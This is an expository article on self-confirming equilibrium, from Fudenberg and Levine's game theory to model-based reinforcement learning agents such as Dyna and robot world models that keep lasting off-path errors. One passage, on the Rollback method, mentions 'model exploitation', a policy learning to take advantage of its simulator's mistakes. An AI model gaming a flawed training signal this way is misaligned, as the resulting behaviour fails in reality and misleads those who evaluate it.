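# Self-confirming equilibrium and the lasting errors of learned simulators

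## Agents that learn inside a model built from their own experience

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict how the environment responds, and then practises on those predictions. This practice takes few resources, and on a physical machine it is also safer. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes two robot systems, World-Env and VLA-RFT, that use learned simulators to reduce risky or irreversible physical interaction.

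When an agent learns inside a model built from its own experience, its behaviour determines what data the model is trained on. The model can therefore be right about everything the agent does but wrong about what it never tries, and the agent can't detect the mistake from its own data. Game theorists call such a state a self-confirming equilibrium.

### The terms of a decision process

At each time step the agent is in a *state* $s$, a description of its situation (in a maze, the square it stands on). It takes an *action* $a$, receives a numerical *reward* $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$. Two functions describe the environment completely: the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and the reward $r(s,a)$. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this pair a "model". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that economists use the same word for a specification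 of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept.

A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face amount. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

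$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\Big]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state.

The remaining term is *occupancy*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair in the real environment. Rawat gives the formula:

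$$\nu^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares add up to one. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and can reach an office through a corridor or across a courtyard. It then returns to the depot and starts again. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the policy always chooses the corridor, the robot takes the corridor at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives that pair an occupancy of $0.1/(1-0.81)$, or about 0.53. Returning from the office accounts for the other 0.47, and crossing the courtyard has an occupancy of zero.

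A state-action pair is *on-path* if it has positive occupancy under the current policy and *off-path* otherwise. The expected value of a policy from its starting state is the sum of $\nu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, divided by $1-\gamma$, so off-path rewards contribute nothing to it. If a corridor delivery earns 1 and the return trip earns 0, the robot's policy has an expected value of about 5.3, regardless of what a courtyard delivery would have earned.

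Most real agents receive camera images or text and never see the state itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model that builds an internal state from the history of observations and actions, and predicts from that state. The definitions carry over if $s$ stands for the internal state.

### The loop, from Dyna to a robot arm

A *world model* is a learned predictor of the next state and reward, given the current state and action. It consists of an estimate $\hat P$ of $P$ and an estimate $\hat r$ of $r$. If each predicted state is used as the input to the next prediction, the world model becomes a *learned simulator*, and the chain of predicted steps is an *imagined rollout*. Wang and colleagues contrast learned simulators with physics simulators, which may come with explicit assumptions about where they are valid, whereas a learned simulator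 depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them.

An agent that learns in its own simulator repeats the following steps.

1. It acts in the real environment under its current policy.
2. It stores each transition: state, action, reward, next state.
3. It refits the world model to the stored transitions.
4. It improves the policy on imagined rollouts.
5. It acts again, now under the improved policy, and so collects different transitions.

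Dyna, a class of programs that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, is a simple example. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes an inner loop in which each pass is either a real or a hypothetical experience. On each pass, the program picks a state, uses its policy to choose an action, and obtains a next state and a reward, which come from the world in a real experience and from the world model in a hypothetical one. It then adjusts its estimate of the state's value and strengthens or weakens its tendency to take that action. Only real experiences update the world model.

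Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. For every real step, the program took $k$ hypothetical ones. With $k=0$, which is pure trial and error, each early trip to the goal added one more step to the learned route. With $k=100$, the program generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. So hypothetical steps can replace many real ones, at least in a maze small enough for a table to hold every square and move.

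*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a physical robot arm. It starts with a general video-prediction model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, and adapts it to each task using 20 human demonstrations. The arm then practises the task, with a person sometimes intervening, and the system records the attempts. The system creates variants of a recorded stretch of movement by slightly perturbing its action sequence. The world model predicts the video each variant would have produced, and a separate reward model labels the result as a success or failure. The policy trains on both real and synthetic transitions, while the world model trains further on the new recordings in parallel.

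The arm succeeded 82% of the time on average across five manipulation tasks, compared with 56% for a method that uses human help but no world model. It also needed fewer training steps, 23,000 rather than 56,000. The gain varied by task, and on the assembly task the arm succeeded only 42% of the time, compared with 10% for the other method.

Xue and colleagues do not fully trust their own simulator, because a small error at each imagined step adds up in the value estimate, roughly as $\sum_k \gamma^k \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the error at step $k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant error of 0.01 adds up to one unit of value. They therefore balance successful and failed synthetic examples, and they give synthetic data less weight while the policy's choice of action is still uncertain. They also keep the perturbed movements close to ones the arm actually made, which keeps the model near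 its data but means the policy learns little from the model about very different movements.

### What separates the loop from ordinary supervised learning

Refitting a world model looks like any other prediction problem. The input is a state and an action, the target is what came next, and training lowers the prediction error. But somebody who trains a program to recognise animals in photographs has a collection of photographs that stays the same whatever the program predicts. In the loop, the policy chooses the inputs. The probability of finding a given transition in the training data splits into two factors:

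$$\Pr(s,a,s') = \nu^{\pi}(s,a)\; P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Changing the policy changes the first factor but not the second. The robot may cross the courtyard more or less often, but the courtyard stays just as passable.

The usual training loss inherits the first factor as a set of weights. *CoMAP* (2026), which pairs a language-model agent with a world model that predicts text, first fits that model by minimising the negative log probability of the next states that really occurred. With plenty of data, and leaving out a constant that no model can reduce, a loss of this kind amounts to

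$$L(\hat P) = \sum_{s,a} \nu^{\pi}(s,a)\; D\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$$

where $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. Off-path pairs have weight zero. The model can predict anything at all there and its loss stays the same.

Real systems depart from the formula in a few ways. They usually keep old transitions, so the formula's weights are a mixture over all the policies the agent has followed, and a pair that is off-path now may still be in the stored data. The set of pairs on which a model has been trained or checked, its *coverage*, can therefore be wider than the current path. A neural network also shares its parameters across all inputs, so training on on-path data changes its off-path predictions too, making them better or worse without testing them. Finally, many policies choose actions partly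 at random, so strictly speaking no reachable pair has zero weight. This randomness helps little with pairs that are many deviations away, since a detour that takes ten deviations in a row, each with a probability of 1%, occurs on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

Sutton's paper contains a clean example of a lasting off-path error. He let three versions of Dyna learn a maze in which only a long route led to the goal. After 3,000 steps he opened a shortcut and left the long route unchanged. Two versions kept taking the long route and collected reward at the same rate as before. One of them, Dyna-Q−, always took the action with the highest estimated value in the real maze, and its model assumed that any untried move earned nothing and left the agent in place. Bumping into a wall has the same result, so the model's entry for moving into the shortcut was now false whether or not the agent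 had tried that move before the shortcut opened. More planning could not have helped, because every simulated attempt would have used that entry.

The third version, Dyna-Q+, found the shortcut. It added a bonus to each action's reward, and the bonus grew with the time since the program had last tried that action. Because of the bonus, the program did slightly worse in the first 3,000 steps, and Sutton expected it to eventually fall behind in a maze that never changes.

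In a companion experiment, Sutton instead blocked a short route that the programs were using and opened a longer one. The false entry in their models now lay on the path they were taking, so they could hardly avoid running into it. Both Dyna-Q versions found the new route after about 800 steps. The oldest version, Dyna-AHC, collected almost no reward for the rest of the run, which shows that data contradicting a model do not guarantee that the policy recovers.

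### Who gathers the data in current systems

A present-day simulator's exposure to this problem depends on where its data come from. *Rollback* (2026), a method for improving policies inside a world model, is probably the purest recent case. It keeps refitting the model on real transitions produced by recent policies, using a small set of added parameters so that each update takes little compute. The paper calls such refitting a general requirement for learned simulators used to train policies, because an improving policy drifts toward the states that the simulator's data cover least. Without refitting, the policy can learn to take advantage of the simulator's mistakes, a failure known as model exploitation. But refitting adds no new data about states that the policy never visits.

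*CoMAP* draws on the agent's own rollouts and demonstrations by an expert. To prepare the agent to revise its choices, the system returns the environment to an earlier state and runs it forward twice, once from the action the agent proposed and once from the expert's. Both outcomes come from the environment itself, so the agent learns what would have followed from a choice it did not make. A robot arm cannot make this comparison, since each run on physical hardware, as Xue and colleagues note, reveals only one action and its outcome.

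People gathered most of the data for DreamDojo, a robot simulator from NVIDIA. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, the first training stage used 44,000 hours of first-person video of humans, with no robot involved, and the second fitted the simulator to a particular robot. Human video can cover many things the robot's own policy would never try. How much of it carries over from a human hand to a gripper is a separate question, which only the second stage addresses directly.

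Some developers do not refit the model during policy training. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), a robot policy trains inside a frozen world model that predicts both vision and touch. The policy generates several action sequences from one real starting observation, the world model simulates each one, and a frozen reward model scores the results. This training cannot correct the world model, which can therefore stay wrong even about the results of actions the policy takes. Running the policy on the robot can reveal these errors, but they persist until somebody retrains the model.

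The harder cases are errors that remain however long the agent keeps acting, storing data and refitting its model. If the delivery robot's model has the wrong colour for the courtyard paving, the robot loses nothing. But if a courtyard delivery would earn 2 and the model predicts 0, the robot forgoes half the reward it could have had each day, and its records look exactly the same as in the first case. Which errors can the loop never reveal, and when do they matter?

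## Self-confirming equilibrium in game theory

Game theorists came to study undetectable errors through people who play the same game many times and learn about one another as they go. Each player sees only what the others did, not what they would have done if play had gone differently, so false beliefs about untried moves can last. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1993) named this state and gave a general definition of it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*.

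### The definition

An extensive-form game is a tree of moves. Each branching point, or *node*, belongs to one of the players or to Nature, which represents chance. Each branch is an action, and every route through the tree ends at a terminal node, which has a payoff for each player. A player does not always know which node she is at. In a card game, for example, she can't see the other hands. The nodes she cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and she must choose the same way at all of them.

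A player's *strategy* gives an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set where the player might have to move, including those that play never reaches. Here, an information set is on-path if play reaches it with positive probability when everybody follows their strategies, and off-path otherwise.

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the others' strategies, and those beliefs are correct. Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium still requires best responses, but beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play.

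To write this out, let player $i$'s belief $\mu_i$ be a probability distribution over the strategies $\pi_{-i}$ that the other players might be using. If $z$ stands for a terminal node and $u_i(z)$ for her payoff there, her expected payoff from strategy $s_i$ is

$$u_i(s_i,\mu_i) = \sum_{z} u_i(z) \int p(z \mid s_i, \pi_{-i})\; \mu_i(d\pi_{-i})$$

where $p$ is the probability of ending at $z$. A combination of strategies $\sigma$ is a self-confirming equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every strategy $s_i$ that she uses with positive probability, there is a belief $\mu_i$ such that

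1. $s_i$ maximises $u_i(\cdot,\mu_i)$, and
2. $\mu_i$ gives probability 1 to the others' true behaviour at every information set that play reaches when $i$ uses $s_i$ and the others follow $\sigma$.

A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs at every information set in the tree. This is stronger than what self-confirming equilibrium requires, so every Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) sets out a few assumptions under which learning can lead to such a state. Players' beliefs must approach the frequencies they observe, and their initial opinions must not be so firm that no evidence could change them. Players must not try to steer their opponents' future play with punishments or rewards, and they must eventually stop experimenting and take whatever action they think best. All of this presupposes that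 play settles down, but it can cycle instead.

### A false belief that holds an outcome in place

The same paper contains a two-player example, a much simplified version of a model of American inflation by Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha. A policy maker chooses high or low inflation. A representative consumer sees the choice and then, in effect, chooses high or low unemployment. The policy maker gets 2 if unemployment is low and another 1 if inflation is low. The consumer's payoffs lead her to choose low unemployment either way, so low inflation would earn the policy maker 3.

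Now suppose the policy maker believes that low inflation causes high unemployment. She expects a payoff of 1 from low inflation and 2 from high inflation, so she chooses high inflation. Unemployment is low and her payoff is 2, as she expected. (Fudenberg and Levine give her payoff as 1, but the payoffs they list add up to 2.) She gets one unit less each time than she would from low inflation, but nothing she observes contradicts her beliefs.

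The policy maker here is one person with one belief. Often many people occupy the same role in a game, and their beliefs may differ. Suppose each shopkeeper in a town sells either for cash or on credit. A cash sale earns 1, while a credit sale earns 2 if the customer pays and loses 1 if she does not. Customers face a penalty for not paying, so they always pay. The shopkeepers who sell on credit know this from experience and have no reason to change. Those who sell only for cash believe that customers would default, and they can hold this belief indefinitely because they never offer credit.

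Fudenberg and Levine give an abstract game with this structure. They call such an equilibrium *heterogeneous* because people in the same role hold different beliefs. In a *unitary* equilibrium, a single belief has to justify everything that people in a role do, and it has to be correct everywhere that play reaches. The mixture of cash and credit cannot be unitary. Because some shopkeepers sell on credit, the single belief would have to include the fact that customers pay, and then no shopkeeper would insist on cash. If the shopkeepers pooled their records, they would all learn that customers pay and none would insist on cash.

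### Which outcomes Nash equilibrium can also produce

The inflation example is a unitary equilibrium, and its outcome is also a Nash outcome. If the consumer did plan to respond to low inflation with high unemployment, the policy maker's belief would be true, and high inflation would be her best response. The consumer would have no reason to carry out this plan if inflation were low, but she would lose nothing by having it while inflation stayed high. The plan is therefore allowed in a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that each player's strategy maximize her payoff when the others follow theirs.

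This argument works for two-player games in general. Suppose we replace each player's strategy with the one the other player believes she is using. The beliefs were already correct on the path, so the players' moves and payoffs there stay the same. The beliefs are now correct off the path too. Each player still gets the highest payoff she thought possible, so she has no reason to deviate. The exact result, which Fudenberg and Levine credit to their 1993 paper and to work by Fudenberg and David Kreps, is that *in a two-player game where the players have correct beliefs about Nature, every outcome of a unitary self-confirming equilibrium is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium*.

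The result covers only outcomes, so the beliefs behind an outcome can still be false, and someone can still do worse because of them, as the policy maker does. Both qualifications in the statement are necessary. The shopkeepers and their customers fill only two roles, yet their heterogeneous equilibrium has no Nash counterpart. And if players have to learn the probabilities of Nature's moves from experience, they can be wrong about chance events that lie off the path. Changing an opponent's strategy can't remove that error, because Nature's probabilities are a fixed part of the game.

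With three players, the substitution can also fail because two players hold conflicting beliefs about the third. The standard example comes from Fudenberg and Kreps in 1988. In this retelling, Ann and Ben are business partners. Ann can carry on with the business or call in an arbitrator. If she carries on, Ben has the same choice. The call is anonymous, so the arbitrator has one information set with two nodes, one where Ann called and one where Ben did. The arbitrator then rules for one of the partners.

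| What happens | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody calls, and the arbitrator rules for Ann | 3 | 0 |
| Somebody calls, and the arbitrator rules for Ben | 0 | 3 |

Suppose Ann believes the arbitrator would rule for Ben, and Ben believes the arbitrator would rule for Ann. Each expects 0 from calling and 1 from carrying on, so both carry on. Because the arbitrator never rules, the partners never find out that they disagree.

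No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Let $q$ be the true probability that the arbitrator would rule for Ann. If Ann knows $q$, she carries on only if $3q \le 1$, so $q$ must be at most $1/3$. If Ben knows $q$, he carries on only if $3(1-q) \le 1$, so $q$ must be at least $2/3$. No value of $q$ satisfies both conditions, so at least one partner is passing up a gain, whatever the arbitrator would do.

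A player can also be wrong about how her opponents' choices are correlated. She may think that two opponents would either both help her or both hurt her, when in fact they choose independently. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) point out in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* that staying out of a game can be a best response to such a belief even when it is not a best response to any belief that treats the opponents as independent.

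### The consistent refinement and a corrected theorem

Fudenberg and Levine's 1993 paper also defined a stricter concept, *consistent* self-confirming equilibrium, in which a player's beliefs must be correct at every information set that her opponents could reach by deviating while she keeps to her own strategy. The idea is that she occasionally meets an opponent who deviates, and she learns from what follows.

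This is enough to break the deadlock between Ann and Ben. If Ben occasionally calls the arbitrator by mistake, Ann sees the rulings without ever having called herself. Ben learns the same way from Ann's mistakes. Since the arbitrator cannot tell who called, both partners learn about the same ruling and end up agreeing on $q$. One of them will then want to call. But consistency would not help the policy maker in the inflation game. Only she can choose low inflation, so she cannot learn what follows from it through the consumer's mistakes.

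The 1993 paper claimed that consistency, together with other conditions on beliefs, guarantees a Nash outcome. *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE) by Fudenberg and Levine*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, lists these other conditions as unitary and independent beliefs. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved the theorem with a counterexample and proved a new version that replaces consistency with a more restrictive condition, strong consistency.

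The original theorem's most useful consequence, which concerns games with *observed deviators*, still holds. In these games, anyone who has to move after a departure from the path can tell who departed. Kamada shows that every self-confirming equilibrium in such games is strongly consistent, so unitary and independent beliefs guarantee a Nash outcome. The partners' game is not of this type, because the call is anonymous. A game in which everyone moves once and simultaneously has no off-path information sets, so self-confirming and Nash equilibrium coincide if the players see one another's moves.

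### What a player can infer from other people's payoffs

So far the players have learned only from what they see. But if the policy maker in the inflation game knows the consumer's payoffs, she can work out that the consumer would choose low unemployment after low inflation too. She can then correct her false belief without trying low inflation.

Dekel and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a refinement called *rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium*. They call a strategy paired with a belief a *version* of a player. Each player has a set of versions that the other players might have in mind, and these sets must meet three conditions.

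- Each version's strategy is optimal, given its belief, at every information set that the strategy itself does not rule out.
- Whatever one player expects of another has to come from that other player's set of versions, or from a mixture of them.
- Every version leads to the outcome that actually occurs, so everybody knows the path of play and knows that the others know it.

The phrase "that the strategy itself does not rule out" deliberately limits the first condition. If a player does something that her payoffs gave her no reason to do, the others may reasonably suspect that they were wrong about her payoffs, and they no longer have grounds for predicting her next move from the payoffs they had assumed. Dekel and colleagues show by example that requiring optimal play even after such a move gives predictions that no longer hold once players have slight doubts about one another's payoffs.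 They prove that their own concept is robust to such doubts, provided the doubts about different players are independent.

How much the refinement excludes depends on the payoffs, as the partners' game shows. If the arbitrator likes Ann better, whoever made the call, Ann can work that out, so she expects to win and calls. The deadlock is then not a rationalizable equilibrium, and the same holds, with Ben calling, if the arbitrator prefers Ben. But if the arbitrator wants to rule against whoever called, the best ruling depends on whom the arbitrator suspects. Ann and Ben may each expect to be the one suspected, so both carry on, even though they know the arbitrator's payoffs and reason correctly from them. So even a rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium can have an outcome that no Nash equilibrium has.

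The refinement is much stronger in two-stage games where each player sees all earlier moves, such as the inflation game. In these games it gives the same answer as *backward induction*, which finds the best choice at the last move and then works back to the first.

Players can sometimes draw conclusions about play they never see. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, extend the idea to players who observe only part of the result, such as bidders in an auction who learn the winning price but not the losing bids. In their opening example, two people play matching pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. An outsider can stay out and get 0, or go in and get the first player's payoff plus 0.1.

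If the two play only when the outsider goes in, an outsider who always stays out has no reason to expect skilled play from them. She may fear that her player would lose, and nothing will correct her. If they play in every round, even when she stays out, she knows that they have been watching each other and learning. If she also believes their play has settled down, she can infer that it is the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, where each side wins half the time. Going in is then worth 0.1 on average, so she should do it even though she has not seen a single round.

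All of these inferences require the other players to have payoffs and knowledge that one can reason about. Nature has neither, so rationalizability cannot correct a player's mistaken belief about an untried chance event. And as Dekel and colleagues acknowledge, a player who knows an opponent's monetary rewards may still not know her payoffs, because she may also care about fairness or want to punish somebody.

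### Conjectural and subjective equilibrium

Parts of the idea are older than its name. In 1977 the economist Frank Hahn described a *conjectural equilibrium* in which firms know their current profits but wrongly expect to lose by changing their prices, so almost any price level can persist. Pierpaolo Battigalli gave a general definition in his undergraduate dissertation at Bocconi University in 1987. According to Fudenberg and Kamada, his definition amounts to self-confirming equilibrium with unitary and independent beliefs, as does the *subjective equilibrium* that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993, the same year as Fudenberg and Levine's paper. Fudenberg and Levine added heterogeneous and correlated beliefs.

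Conjectural equilibrium now refers to a family of concepts that differ in what the players observe. In the 1993 definition, every player sees the moves actually made. Battigalli and Bordoli (2022), in *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium*, use "self-confirming" for the wider case of imperfect feedback and call a belief *confirmed* if the player who holds it correctly predicts her own observations. The less she observes, the more errors her confirmed beliefs can contain, including errors about what the others do on the path of play. Dekel and colleagues find that the conjectural and self-confirming concepts coincide in two-player games where the players observe a deterministic path of play.

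Fudenberg and Levine doubt that Hahn's firms would stay mistaken for long. Real firms make small price changes all the time, they see their rivals do the same, and inflation keeps shifting the real price of everything they sell. Each of these changes shows a firm a little of what lies next to its current price, and it can improve step by step until it reaches at least a local maximum. For a false belief to last, trying the alternative has to be rare or expensive, or a small trial has to be uninformative about a large change. (Some false beliefs survive even among patient players who experiment a good deal.)

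### Does the concept predict too little?

The objection that an economist could explain any behaviour by inventing a suitable belief about moves that nobody makes applies equally to Nash equilibrium in two-player games with known odds, because unitary self-confirming equilibria allow the same outcomes there. Nash equilibrium supports these outcomes with threats that nobody would carry out, and a mistaken belief is often a more plausible explanation. In one such case, Fudenberg and Levine ask why the consumer would want to punish the policy maker for low inflation. The consumer needs no such motive if the policy maker is wrong to expect the punishment.

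Off-path beliefs must also make the observed behaviour optimal, and often no belief can. Suppose the policy maker valued low inflation at 3 instead of 1. Low inflation would then give her at least 3 and high inflation at most 2, whatever she believed about unemployment, so she could not be stuck at high inflation. In general, a false belief can sustain an action only if the action gives the player at least as much as the worst payoff she can imagine from each alternative.

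On the path of play, self-confirming equilibrium has as much force as Nash equilibrium. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009), a survey of the field, illustrates this with speculative trade. Suppose people trade an asset only because each expects to profit at the other's expense. Their gains and losses add up to zero, so they cannot all make money on average. Those who lose can see their losses because they actually trade. There is therefore no steady state in which they all keep trading and all expect to gain, whatever anyone believes off the path.

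Some evidence also suggests that unobserved mistakes are large in practice. In an earlier study of laboratory data, Fudenberg and Levine distinguished between losses that players could recognise from their own experience and losses they could discover only by trying something else. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Responders who rejected low offers knew how much they gave up, but proposers often gave away more than they needed to, had no way of knowing it, and lost three to five times as much. In the centipede game, two people take turns deciding whether to stop or let a pot of money keep growing. People who stopped too early lost seven times as much as the altruists who knowingly gave money away at the end.

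These ratios measure how much people lose by acting on untested beliefs. They are weaker evidence about equilibrium, because laboratory subjects typically play only about ten rounds. Fudenberg and Levine note that estimating how often opponents reject any one offer takes several trials, so subjects gain little by experimenting in such a short session. Some of the mistakes might have disappeared over a hundred rounds.

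The complaint is right that a game can have several self-confirming equilibria and that the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach. A policy maker who starts by believing that inflation has no effect on unemployment chooses low inflation in the first round and gets 3 from then on. One who starts with the opposite belief gets 2, in the same economy and with the same consumer. To predict the outcome, an economist would have to know what the policy maker believed before she had any data.

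## The same equilibrium between one agent and its world model

The policy maker in the inflation game could have been just as stuck if there were no consumer and a fixed law linked unemployment to inflation. An agent with a world model is in that position, with the environment in place of the other players and the model in place of a player's beliefs about them. A *self-confirming pair* is a policy $\pi$ and a world model $(\hat P, \hat r)$ that meet two conditions.

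1. The policy is optimal in the model. If $\hat V$ stands for values under $\hat P$ and $\hat r$, then $\hat V^{\pi}(s) \ge \hat V^{\pi'}(s)$ for every state $s$ and every policy $\pi'$.
2. The model is exact on the policy's path: $\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) = P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and $\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a)$ whenever $\nu^{\pi}(s,a) > 0$.

An imagined rollout that follows $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$ passes through the same states as a real run, with the same probabilities and rewards. The first state-action pair is on-path, so the model predicts the next state correctly, which leads to another on-path pair, and the same argument applies at every later step. Hence $\hat V^{\pi}(s_0) = V^{\pi}(s_0)$. The agent forecasts its own expected return correctly, so comparing forecasts with results will not reveal a mistake. The model can still contain any *blind spot*, meaning an off-path error that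 leaves $\pi$ optimal in the model.

### A corridor and a bridge

Suppose a robot makes one delivery per time step and can go through a corridor, for a reward of 6, or over a bridge, for a reward of 10. Its model correctly predicts the reward for the corridor but predicts only 4 for the bridge.

The robot takes the corridor because 6 is more than 4. It collects 6, as predicted, and refits its model to a record that contains only corridor trips. Both conditions hold, so nothing changes on later trips, and the robot collects 4 less than it could on each one. With a discount factor of 0.9, its policy is worth 60 and the best policy is worth 100, but the model values the best policy at 40.

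The exact figure for the bridge doesn't matter as long as it is below 6. If the model predicted 8, it would still be wrong, but the robot would cross, record a 10 and correct the entry. The same environment also has self-confirming pairs that don't reduce the robot's reward. A robot that always crosses the bridge can have any figure below 10 for the corridor and still earn the maximum.

### Nature cannot carry out a threat

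In a two-player game, the outcome of a unitary self-confirming equilibrium is also a Nash outcome if the players are right about Nature. For example, a keeper on the bridge might be able to wave the robot through or charge a toll of 6. She would wave it through, so crossing would yield 10, but the robot's model predicts the toll and a net payoff of 4. If she planned to charge instead, the robot would still take the corridor and she would still never have to act, but the prediction would be true. The corridor is therefore a Nash outcome, which a fully informed robot could also reach.

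Without the keeper, nobody can change the bridge's payoff of 10 to make the prediction true. A Nash equilibrium with only one player is an optimal policy, so its payoff is also 10. The robot gets 6, which is less than any equilibrium with correct beliefs would give it. In this sense, one agent facing nature can do worse than two players can.

A lone agent also has no opponents, so it can't learn about the bridge from their occasional mistakes. All its evidence comes from its own actions, unless it can watch others. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), a master's thesis on players who distrust their own models, proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of self-confirming action profiles. A camera that showed the robot what other vehicles earn on the bridge would have this effect.

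A lone agent has one advantage over players in a game, since it makes every move itself and can plan an experiment that goes several steps off the equilibrium path. Patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about play one step off the path, but Fudenberg and Levine note that false beliefs about play two or more steps off it can persist however patient the players are. The player who would move at the second step seldom gets the chance and has little reason to experiment there.

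### The same state in control theory and economics

Engineers studied this problem before game theorists named it. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work on adaptive control, in which a controller must learn about a system while running it. In *certainty equivalence*, the controller picks the model that makes its data most likely, then acts as if that model were true. In 1974 Petr Mandl proved that the estimates converge to the truth if any two candidate models differ at every state-action pair, because any action then produces data that can distinguish them. The robot's problem doesn't meet this condition because a model with the bridge at 4 and a model with the bridge at 10 agree about the corridor.

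Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya showed in 1979 what happens when Mandl's condition fails. The estimates approach a limit $\hat P$ whose optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) = P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \quad \text{for all } s, s'$$

So the model is right about the actions the policy takes, which is condition 2. Their result is about convergence to such a state, not only about whether an agent that started there would stay.

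*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to current systems such as DreamerV3 and STORM. These programs fit a world model to stored real experience and train the policy only on imagined rollouts, a split the paper calls analogous to certainty equivalence. The model and the policy can then settle into a self-consistent but suboptimal state. However, the classical theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and solves its model exactly, and neither is true of these programs.

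Economists also apply self-confirming equilibrium to a single decision maker. *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2024) relates this version to the long-run behaviour of optimal learners. In machine learning, the term has appeared mainly in multi-agent settings. In *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, the beliefs are about an opponent's actions, and one network learns both the belief and the policy.

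The survey by Rawat has a broader concept, the *rest point*. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters. A planning rule $G$ turns them into a policy, $G(\theta)$, and a learning rule $F$ adjusts them after each real transition:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, F(\theta;\, s, a, r, s')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. A rest point $\theta^*$ is a set of parameters at which the model is consistent with the data that its own policy $G(\theta^*)$ generates.

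If the learning rule makes no change on average when the predictions are correct, every self-confirming pair is a rest point. But a rest point need not be self-confirming, because Rawat's planning rule may return a policy that is merely better than the last one, and his rest points include cases where the model is only the best available fit. He explains that the policy at a rest point need not be optimal when no available model is true. It can also be suboptimal when a true model is available, as in the bridge example. The robot's software could represent a bridge with a reward of 10, but the robot never collects the data that would lead it to that model.

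How likely is an agent to get stuck? Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study an agent that starts with some data, fits the best model in a known set, and always takes the action that looks best. They call a model a *decoy* if its optimal policy is suboptimal in reality and the model agrees completely with reality about what that policy produces. A decoy and its policy form a self-confirming pair that costs reward. The paper proves that, when the set of models is finite and contains the truth, the existence of a decoy decides the matter:

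- If there is no decoy, the agent's total loss grows only logarithmically with time, whatever data it starts with.
- If there is one, then for some starting data the agent has a positive probability of following the decoy's policy in every later round. Its expected loss then grows in proportion to time.

The second result covers episodic reinforcement learning, where agents make several moves in a row. The theorem shows that the trap can occur, but the probability it guarantees can be extremely small, and it doesn't show how often engineers should expect the trap in practice.

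### Is the policy optimal in the model?

The policy is usually only approximately optimal. Programs like DreamerV3 improve it by small adjustments on imagined rollouts, and they may stop well short of the best policy the model allows. This can let more errors persist. If training can stop with a shortfall of 1 per trip, the robot may stay in the corridor even when its model has the bridge at 6.5. But more planning would fix this particular mistake, because the model already ranks the routes correctly.

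Dyna-Q, as Rawat describes it, departs from condition 1 in another way. Its planning steps use only state-action pairs that the agent has already visited, so the value of an untried action stays where the programmer set it. Suppose both routes start with a value of 0 and the robot breaks ties at random. Half the time it takes the corridor first, which raises the corridor's value above 0. Without random exploration, it then never tries the bridge.

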